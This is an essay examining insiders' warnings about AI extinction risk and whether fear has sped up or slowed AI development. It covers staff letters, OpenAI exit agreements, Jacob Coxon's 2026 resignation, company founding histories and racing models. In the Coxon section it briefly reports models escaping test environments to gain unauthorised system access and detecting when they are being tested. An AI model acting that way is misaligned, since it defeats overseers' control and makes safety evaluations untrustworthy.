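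Confidentiality terms restrict what a worried employee can say. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but her best evidence may be a test result from an unreleased model. In that case, she can say that she is frightened but not exactly why. This may be partly why insiders' warnings are often vague. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models, yet called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

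Staff may also underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that the others disagree. Suppose seven of the ten researchers on a team think their project is dangerous. Each of the seven has heard a colleague joke about doomers and has never heard anyone admit to worrying, so each guesses that only one or two others share the concern. All seven stay quiet, and each takes the others' silence as further evidence that few colleagues are worried.

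### How a public statement can end the silence

Pluralistic ignorance is the easiest of these four causes to remove, because people only need accurate information about one another. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in an experiment in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020. Among 500 young married men in Riyadh, 87% privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure for their group, and 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Several months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

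A public statement can create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager told each of the seven worried researchers separately that six colleagues agreed, each would know the number but not whether the others knew it. If all seven signed an open letter, each would also know that the others knew. This matters most when people will act only if they expect others to join them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the staff statement of July 2026 because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

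It's unclear how much pluralistic ignorance there was inside AI companies to begin with. Coxon's account suggests there was little at Anthropic, since he had heard senior people express their fears in private. If colleagues already know one another's views, a public statement mainly informs outsiders. Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible between companies, because a researcher at Meta has few chances to hear what people at OpenAI say privately. To measure it, researchers would have to ask employees both how likely they think extinction is and how they expect their colleagues to answer. Nobody seems to have published such a survey.

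### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

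Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but such a threat works by getting people to sign, and the company would have had to carry it out only against those who refused.

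Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said the clauses conflicted with the company's mission, and that former staff who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

### From 13 signatures to 1,171

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. Ordinary protections for whistleblowers, they argued, were inadequate because those mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

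- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for such criticism
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

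Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees and two of the former ones withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed openly while employed at a frontier AI company. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate.

Three months later, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Gavin Newsom to approve the California bill on catastrophic risks that he went on to veto. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, which all opposed the bill. In 2025 California passed another law, SB 53, which protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a danger to the authorities or within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous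 channel for reports. The law may not protect people who train models, and a post on X does not count as a report to the authorities.

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

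They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The tools would give governments and companies the option to do so without committing them to it. The statement also does not mention extinction, so people with very different estimates of the risk could support it, as they could the one-sentence statement of 2023.

Many of the signatories held senior posts. The statement's website shows twenty signatories first: eight from Anthropic, four from OpenAI or its foundation, four from Google, three from Meta and Schulman from Thinking Machines. They include Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The website presumably puts famous names first, so these counts don't show how support was spread across the companies.

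Some of the 76 signatories who added comments in a personal capacity went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people had to coordinate to survive. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock. In 2024, colleagues of Gao's had withheld their names when they signed a milder statement.

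But the growth from 13 to 1,171 signatures overstates how much bolder staff became, because the later signatories were asking a government to act rather than criticising their employers as the 13 had. Some also signed below their own chief executive. For a researcher at Anthropic, signing in July 2026 may have been the comfortable choice. The signatories were also a minority of the industry's employees, since the survey of Anthropic's staff alone drew 1,334 responses a month later.

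### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and had worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

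According to Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

In an interview the next day, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that colleagues sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pressing on. He was therefore accusing Anthropic of behaving irresponsibly by taking part in the race, and he reported no broken rule. The 2024 letter had described this situation, in which an employee fears a catastrophe but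 has no illegal act to report.

Recent incidents made his warning easier to believe. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of test environments that summer and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. Coxon also told Mills that models now detect when people are testing them, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

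The posts had over 100 million views by the next morning and 169 million by 13 September, according to the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts received when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Fewer people than that saw the posts, because X can count the same person more than once, though some reports treated views as people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described a surge in public attention to AI risk. They noted that several chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it, which makes it hard to say how much of the attention was due to Coxon.

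Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon publicly within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, a longer period than the one Coxon mentioned. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed and added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

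Researchers had quit with public warnings before. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes a week in February when several people who worked on safeguards left OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, finds that the September warning was different because important staff who were staying at Anthropic endorsed it. Without the endorsements from Hubinger and Marks, Anthropic could have presented Coxon as one unhappy employee.

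Anthropic gave no immediate comment to the Associated Press, but Amodei soon said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published an essay on how the industry should proceed. As paddo reads it, Amodei's plan was to keep building, so he and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. They do seem to have agreed about the size of the danger, but they differed about whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly. Agreement from an employer can mean little, since Amodei could accept nearly everything Coxon said about the danger that made him leave and still continue to train models.

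### Was four months long enough to know?

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". He argues that Coxon and the researchers who supported him lacked the experience and credentials to predict mass extinction, and that well-paid young men were reacting to their own "card tricks". But he accepts that automated hacking has become much faster and more frightening, and that their alarm about it is broadly authentic.

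Bode is right about the four months, since Coxon, the best source, gave Mills the same figure. Coxon must therefore have joined in about May 2026, though he did not give an exact date. Fortune's headline wrongly credits him with three years at "the lab". According to the article, the three years cover both companies, so he spent more than two and a half of them at OpenAI.

Four months at Anthropic was too short for him to judge how it makes its most important decisions, and he admitted that he had not seen it compromise safety. But he had time to learn what colleagues say over lunch, and Hubinger, who has worked there since 2023, and Marks both confirmed what he said about their beliefs. He had also worked on both sides of the race between the companies, which gave him an advantage in describing it.

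Bode's objection about credentials is stronger, because training language models doesn't qualify anyone to say how a civilisation might end. But nobody is qualified to say that, and several of the field's most eminent scientists share the concern. Bode also describes Coxon as expecting software to gain human-level awareness. Coxon warned about what AI systems could do, such as hacking and acquiring resources, neither of which requires consciousness.

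### What speaking up cost

| Person | Position | Known cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI (2024) | Left his job and risked most of his family's wealth | Kept his equity and became a prominent forecaster |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of a safety team, OpenAI (2024) | Left his job | Joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (2024) | None known | Still worked there in 2026 |
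| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic (2026) | Left his job and lost all his Anthropic equity | Became famous and said he would leave the industry |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science, Anthropic (2026) | None known | His chief executive largely agreed with the warning |

Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also left after raising concerns in September 2026. Both moved into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

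The clearest accusation of punishment comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He said he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about poor security, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI said it had fired him over a leak, and denied that raising concerns had led to his departure. The memo was about foreign spies stealing company secrets rather than extinction. He later founded an investment fund that bets on AI and attracted more than a billion dollars.

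Most of these people could expect to find another well-paid job or a grant, because AI companies were competing for researchers with their skills. An office manager or a contractor who labels data would have had fewer options. News reports also mainly cover people who spoke publicly, so someone who raised a concern in a meeting and then missed a promotion wouldn't appear in them.

Senior staff seem to have spoken more freely in 2026, which would fit Marks's remark that they worry more than junior staff do. But they also have more money, better job prospects and more influence over how their employer responds, so a junior researcher who agreed with Hubinger would have taken a greater risk by saying so. Marks's remark is one manager's impression, and it could be wrong if junior staff are less willing to tell managers what they fear.

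OpenAI tried to buy employees' silence in 2024, while Anthropic's chief executive publicly sided with a critic, Hubinger, in 2026. This suggests a difference between the companies, but the cases were two years apart and public opinion had changed. By 2026, OpenAI's own chief scientist was signing a statement about losing control of AI. Anthropic also presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies, so punishing Hubinger would have done it more damage than his post.

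Employees who criticised present harms have sometimes fared worse. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left Google after managers told her to withdraw the *Stochastic Parrots* paper or take Google employees' names off it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company. Critics of the extinction framing could reasonably suspect that companies prefer warnings about future superintelligence, which can make their work sound important, to findings of bias in current products, which give customers a reason to complain. Two departures from one company can't establish this, however, and OpenAI's exit agreements covered criticism of every kind.

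### Employers outside AI

Far less is known about workplaces that use AI but don't build it. The most quoted figure comes from a Yale University poll of 119 chief executives at a summit organised by the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld in June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Of those polled, 34% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% said within five, a total of 42%. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried.

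That poll is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents had accepted an invitation and answered when extinction risk was front-page news, and the question was about potential rather than likelihood. There is no sign that the 42% ran their companies differently afterwards, for example by delaying the purchase of AI tools.

No one seems to have surveyed chief executives on the same question since. Their companies' disclosures suggest that they worry more about other risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index reported a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. They most often mentioned damage to their reputation, followed by cybersecurity. But companies write these disclosures to warn investors about losses, and since no investor could sue after human extinction, they have little legal reason to mention it.

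Some workers refuse to use AI, but the available figures don't link this to worries about extinction. In a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI software, 31% of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI plans, for instance by refusing to use AI tools. They might do so because they fear for their jobs or think the tools are bad. Writer also has an interest in presenting reluctant staff as a problem that better software could solve.

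The evidence from the weeks after Coxon's resignation is only anecdotal. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes fears that AI could wipe out civilisation reaching "a boil inside the office and around the dinner table". Such conversations surely took place, but there appears to be no published count of how many employees outside the industry refused AI work, turned down a job or resigned because they feared extinction.

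Evidence on hiring and retention comes mostly from AI companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, and that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic's reputation for taking catastrophic risks seriously may have helped. Its rapid growth may also have helped, since it made the company's equity attractive and created more vacancies.

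Staff protests have changed an employer's decision on AI at least once. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The protesters had a specific demand that their own managers could meet. An employee of a bank or a hospital who fears extinction has no equivalent demand, because her employer doesn't train frontier models, and cancelling its chatbot subscription would not make them safer.

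## Whether fear of AI has sped up its development

Some of the people most frightened of AI responded by founding companies to build it. This section examines the claim that warning people AI will be immensely powerful persuades some of them to try to build it first. People who accept that superintelligence could decide humanity's future may shift from asking whether anyone should build it to asking who will. If they trust themselves more than whoever is likely to get there first, they have a reason to start building it too.

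An AI company founder's fear of the technology isn't enough to show that fear sped up its development. The founder might have started the company anyway, for money or out of curiosity, and if not, rivals might have made the same progress. Warnings about AI also excite some people about its power without frightening them.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In the interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby traces the company to a lecture Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that people might be unable to control it. He laughed and had no answer when someone in the audience asked how to stop it, and a year later he was helping to build superintelligence at DeepMind.

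Hassabis's ambition predated that lecture. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. He later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn what he needed to build human-level AI. He told Mallaby that understanding nature would bring him closer to "what I would call God", a scientific or religious motive that has little to do with fear.

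Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first large investor, wasn't acting on fear of AI either. He told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, that his biggest worry was that the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. Hassabis spent a year seeking an invitation to the 2010 summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded it. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, adds that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. He and other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

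Fear more clearly motivated Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Hassabis told Musk in 2012 that superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of humanity. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. But Google's money mattered far more to the company, and Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed the danger. DeepMind would probably have existed without any fear of AI, although it found its first funder at a conference run by people who worried about superintelligence.

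### OpenAI

Fear played a much larger part in OpenAI's founding. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to him. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

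The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the United States to start developing one. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the American project continued after its leaders learned this. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

Musk tried other remedies before he agreed to found a laboratory. Isaacson reports that Musk tried to raise money to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, and that in May 2015 he asked President Obama to regulate AI. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased towards his own species. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated this exchange to 2015, but Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The uncertain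 date is a reason to trust the emails more than the testimony. However, the emails are an incomplete record, because the parties to a bitter dispute chose many of them.

OpenAI's founders planned safeguards. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders were also competing with DeepMind from the start. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned large counter-offers to his recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised the salary of each member of the founding team by $100,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

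Much of this fear was about who would control AI, rather than about AI killing everyone. In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the organization existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but objected that the company structure Musk was negotiating, which would give him initial control, would let him become a dictator too.

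Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the same message that they had let the prospect of "financial return" drive their decisions. That year Brockman asked in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Neither the message nor the journal shows that the fear was a pretence. In January 2018 Brockman wrote privately to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and in the same message he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Concern about safety helped OpenAI hire researchers whom Google and Facebook could pay more, which made the company a stronger competitor whether or not all the founders were equally concerned.

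By 2022 OpenAI was trying to discourage competitors. Willison (2026) quotes an email from that October in which Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a model people could run on their own computers. Altman wanted to do this before another company did, and wrote that it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He may have wanted fewer rivals because he feared a crowded race, but an ambitious chief executive would want fewer rivals even without that fear.

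### Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's founders had set out to balance Google, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. His account is weak evidence, since he had left OpenAI in 2018 and had recently lost a lawsuit against Altman. Anthropic's own explanation, published in 2023, was that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them.

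Fear of AI also helped to fund Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on existential risk for years, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. It is harder to tell how much ambition mattered, because Anthropic's plan for safety research also required it to build models that could compete with the best, and it needed revenue to pay for them. Mallaby says that a culture built around safety has made Anthropic's staff unusually loyal and that this has helped it to take the lead, which would mean that fear has sped up the company's work as well as making it more careful.

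Musk's motives for founding xAI in 2023 were more mixed. In March he signed the pause letter, and that spring he told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company because he needed "to focus on making AI safe". Isaacson also describes Musk's resentment at having funded OpenAI and then been left out, and his worry that rival chatbots would have political views he disliked. Musk had data that would be valuable to an AI company, including more than a trillion Twitter posts and video from Tesla's cars. Fear may have been one of his reasons, but he had enough others to start the company without it.

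In July 2026 Musk said that founding OpenAI to balance Google had ended up accelerating the AI race, and cited Anthropic's later split from OpenAI as an example. This was an unusual admission from someone who had helped found one AI company and was running another, though blaming OpenAI also suited him in his long-running dispute with Altman.

### How much did Yudkowsky contribute?

Altman made the most direct claim that a doomer sped up AI when he wrote on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and being "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity.

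The Spectator's *The end is nigh* supports the part about DeepMind, saying that Yudkowsky helped introduce the company's founders to their first funder. But making an introduction is different from giving a warning, and the funder, Peter Thiel, did not invest out of fear. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, notes that Yudkowsky at first advocated bringing about the Singularity sooner, so some of the interest he aroused may date from before he became a doomer.

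The claim about OpenAI relies more on Altman's word. He was writing more than seven years later about a critic who had been accusing AI developers of endangering everyone, so he may have enjoyed the irony. When he wrote about superintelligence in 2015, he recommended Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, which makes a similar argument to Yudkowsky's. Altman had clearly absorbed the argument before he founded OpenAI, but he could have got it from several people.

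### When joining the race reduces the danger

A founder can fear AI and build it without being inconsistent. Suppose a careful firm's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 30%. If the careful firm stays out, the rival builds the AI and the risk is 30%. If the careful firm enters, it has an even chance of finishing first, so the risk averages 20%. But racing makes both firms hurry, which adds *r* percentage points to both risks, so entering raises the average risk to (20 + *r*)% and reduces the danger only if *r* is below 10.

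| Careful firm's risk | Rival's risk | Risk if the careful firm stays out | Risk if it enters | Entering helps if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% + *r* | 1 point |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% + *r* | 10 points |
| 95% | 98% | 98% | 96.5% + *r* | 1.5 points |

With risks of 1% and 3%, entering can reduce the danger by at most one percentage point, and a little extra haste would cancel that gain. If both risks are ten times as high, the possible gain is too, so someone who becomes more afraid of AI in this way has a stronger motive to build it.

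The last row shows why Yudkowsky, who fears AI more, draws the opposite conclusion. The motive to enter depends on the difference between the two firms' risks. If nearly any superintelligence would kill everyone, even a careful firm would reduce the risk very little by entering. The people with the strongest reason to found a company are those who think extinction is plausible and believe their own caution would make it less likely.

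They may be wrong to trust it. If the careful firm's risk is really 20%, entering brings the total risk to 25% + *r*, which helps only if *r* is below five percentage points. If the firm is no more careful than its rival, entering adds *r* with no benefit. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had reasons to think they would be more responsible than the companies they challenged, but each new company also added a competitor to the race. Nobody has measured *r*, and a founder who wants to build AI has an incentive to underestimate it.

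### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition makes developers less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and builds on it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

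A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much the teams mind losing to one another. When *e* is 0, a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to take greater risks to overtake it. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

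When *e* is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the other team would have to go below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a payoff of 1. If it accepts losing, it has a 50% chance of a payoff of 0.6, worth 0.3 on average, so it has no reason to try to overtake. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. When *e* is 0.2 or below, the leader takes every precaution.

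More teams can also make disaster more likely, because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead over the runner-up is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since they can see exactly how much caution they must give up to win.

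The model leaves out the founders' main argument, because every team in it has the same values and none is careful by nature. But it suggests a problem with that argument, which is that good intentions at the leading company aren't enough, because the leader's safety is limited by how much the *other* team minds losing. Musk's emails about DeepMind are an example of high enmity.

Fear makes developers more cautious in models where disaster hurts only those who cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes that assumption and treats safe development as slower and more costly. A simplified game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does the same, with two developers who are each either always safe or always unsafe. In this game, both developers cut corners if the risk of disaster is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, they may settle on either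 approach, and above 92% both choose safety.

Because extinction would kill the careful developer too, the same game can be changed so that a disaster wipes out both developers' payoffs. Both being unsafe is still a stable outcome at any risk short of certainty, since a developer that is careful alone gives up the prize and still faces the danger. Both being safe is also stable when the risk of disaster is above 52%, but each developer would need to trust the other to be safe.

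### Talk of a race

*Race rhetoric* describes AI development as a contest that one side must win. In the 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that such talk could do harm even without a race. It encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes wider consultation look like a delay. It could also start a real race, because a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to do the same. It could raise the risk of conflict too. In the terms of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, race rhetoric raises enmity.

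People can also be wrong about the rival. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was ahead. Mallaby says that former Biden administration officials told him the Chinese did not care about AI safety, but that academics and company leaders in four Chinese cities raised the subject with him unprompted. Their comments are evidence against the assumption that nobody in China would cooperate, though they don't show what the Chinese government would do.

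Some of the competition was real, since Google had far more computing power and money than OpenAI in 2015. The harmful step is to conclude from a rival's lead that one must win at almost any cost. An unnamed head of an AI company told Mallaby that America needed to stay ahead only until about 2028, when models would start to build their successors and the race would be over. Anyone who believes that has little reason to slow down before then.

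Warnings of extinction can also weaken the case for racing to build AI. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. Warning that AI will give its owner control of the world is more likely to attract competitors than warning that nobody will be able to control it. Altman and Musk seem to have feared both outcomes, but only the prospect of an owner controlling the world gave them a reason to build AI.

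### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The usual reply is that companies would have built powerful AI even if no founders had been afraid of it. Altman assumed this in 2015. A commenter in *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* uses the same argument to defend people who warn about AI, saying that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later, so the only choice was whether anyone gave a warning first.

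Google's position supports the reply. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, told Musk that Google produced about a third of all AI research, and Musk thought OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" against Google. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its GPT models. Many of OpenAI's first recruits already worked in AI or had offers from Google or Facebook, so at first the company mostly moved talent between employers.

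Even if AI would have been developed "sooner or later", fear of it may still have sped it up. Getting AI two years earlier would matter a great deal if safety researchers needed that time. OpenAI does seem to have brought chatbots to the public earlier. Google had developed one but had not released it widely when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it launched Bard within months. It is less clear whether the underlying research also moved faster.

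Google's internal documents would be a good test of whether OpenAI sped up its largest rival, because they would show whether Google changed its budgets and release plans sharply after ChatGPT or already had those plans in place. Lawsuits sometimes make such records public, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did. Historians would still have to judge whether OpenAI's founders would have started it without their fear of Google.

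An experiment could test whether warnings still draw people into the field. Researchers could randomly assign computer-science students to read an article arguing that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the future, one arguing that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, or one on another subject. They could then offer every student introductions to frontier AI companies, safety organisations and employers outside AI, and record where the students applied. No such study seems to exist, although AI companies and the people who warn about them are competing for many of the same graduates.

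## Whether fear has made AI companies slow down

The founders who feared AI but built it anyway usually promised to hold back if it became too dangerous. Their companies have since published safety rules, paused some training and called for a slower pace. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release within weeks. Critics suspect that companies take such steps only when they require little sacrifice or are useful for other reasons.

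A decision is good evidence that fear slowed a company down if it passes three tests:

1. *Cost*: the company gave up something valuable, such as revenue, time or a lead over competitors.
2. *Cause*: it would probably not have made the decision without fear of a catastrophe.
3. *Duration*: it kept to the decision after competitors or investors gave it a reason not to.

The catastrophe need not be extinction, because companies rarely say which disaster they have in mind when they explain a delay.

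The test of cause is the hardest to apply. A company might also slow down because of:

- a technical fault that would annoy customers
- legal liability for damage the model might do
- regulation it expects or wants to prevent
- good publicity
- a shortage of computing power
- staff who would otherwise leave

Some of these reasons come from fear outside the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Officials' fear, rather than OpenAI's own, may well have caused that delay.

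### Claude in 2022 and the pause letter of 2023

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early delay, but Anthropic made a more expensive one. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and become widely known. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, Anthropic explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

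No law required Anthropic to hold Claude back, and no official had asked it to, so the delay is good evidence that fear led the company to give up something of value. But a company with few staff may not have been ready to run a popular product anyway. The delay ended under competition: Anthropic said it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By March 2024 it was releasing models that beat OpenAI's on many tests.

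In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers. It called on governments to impose a pause if companies would not. No company announced such a pause. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and there is no sign that the letter changed its plans. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI that year.

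The letter may have failed partly because it asked companies to act together, which let each wait for the others. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about research, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write rules.

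### The dismissal of Sam Altman

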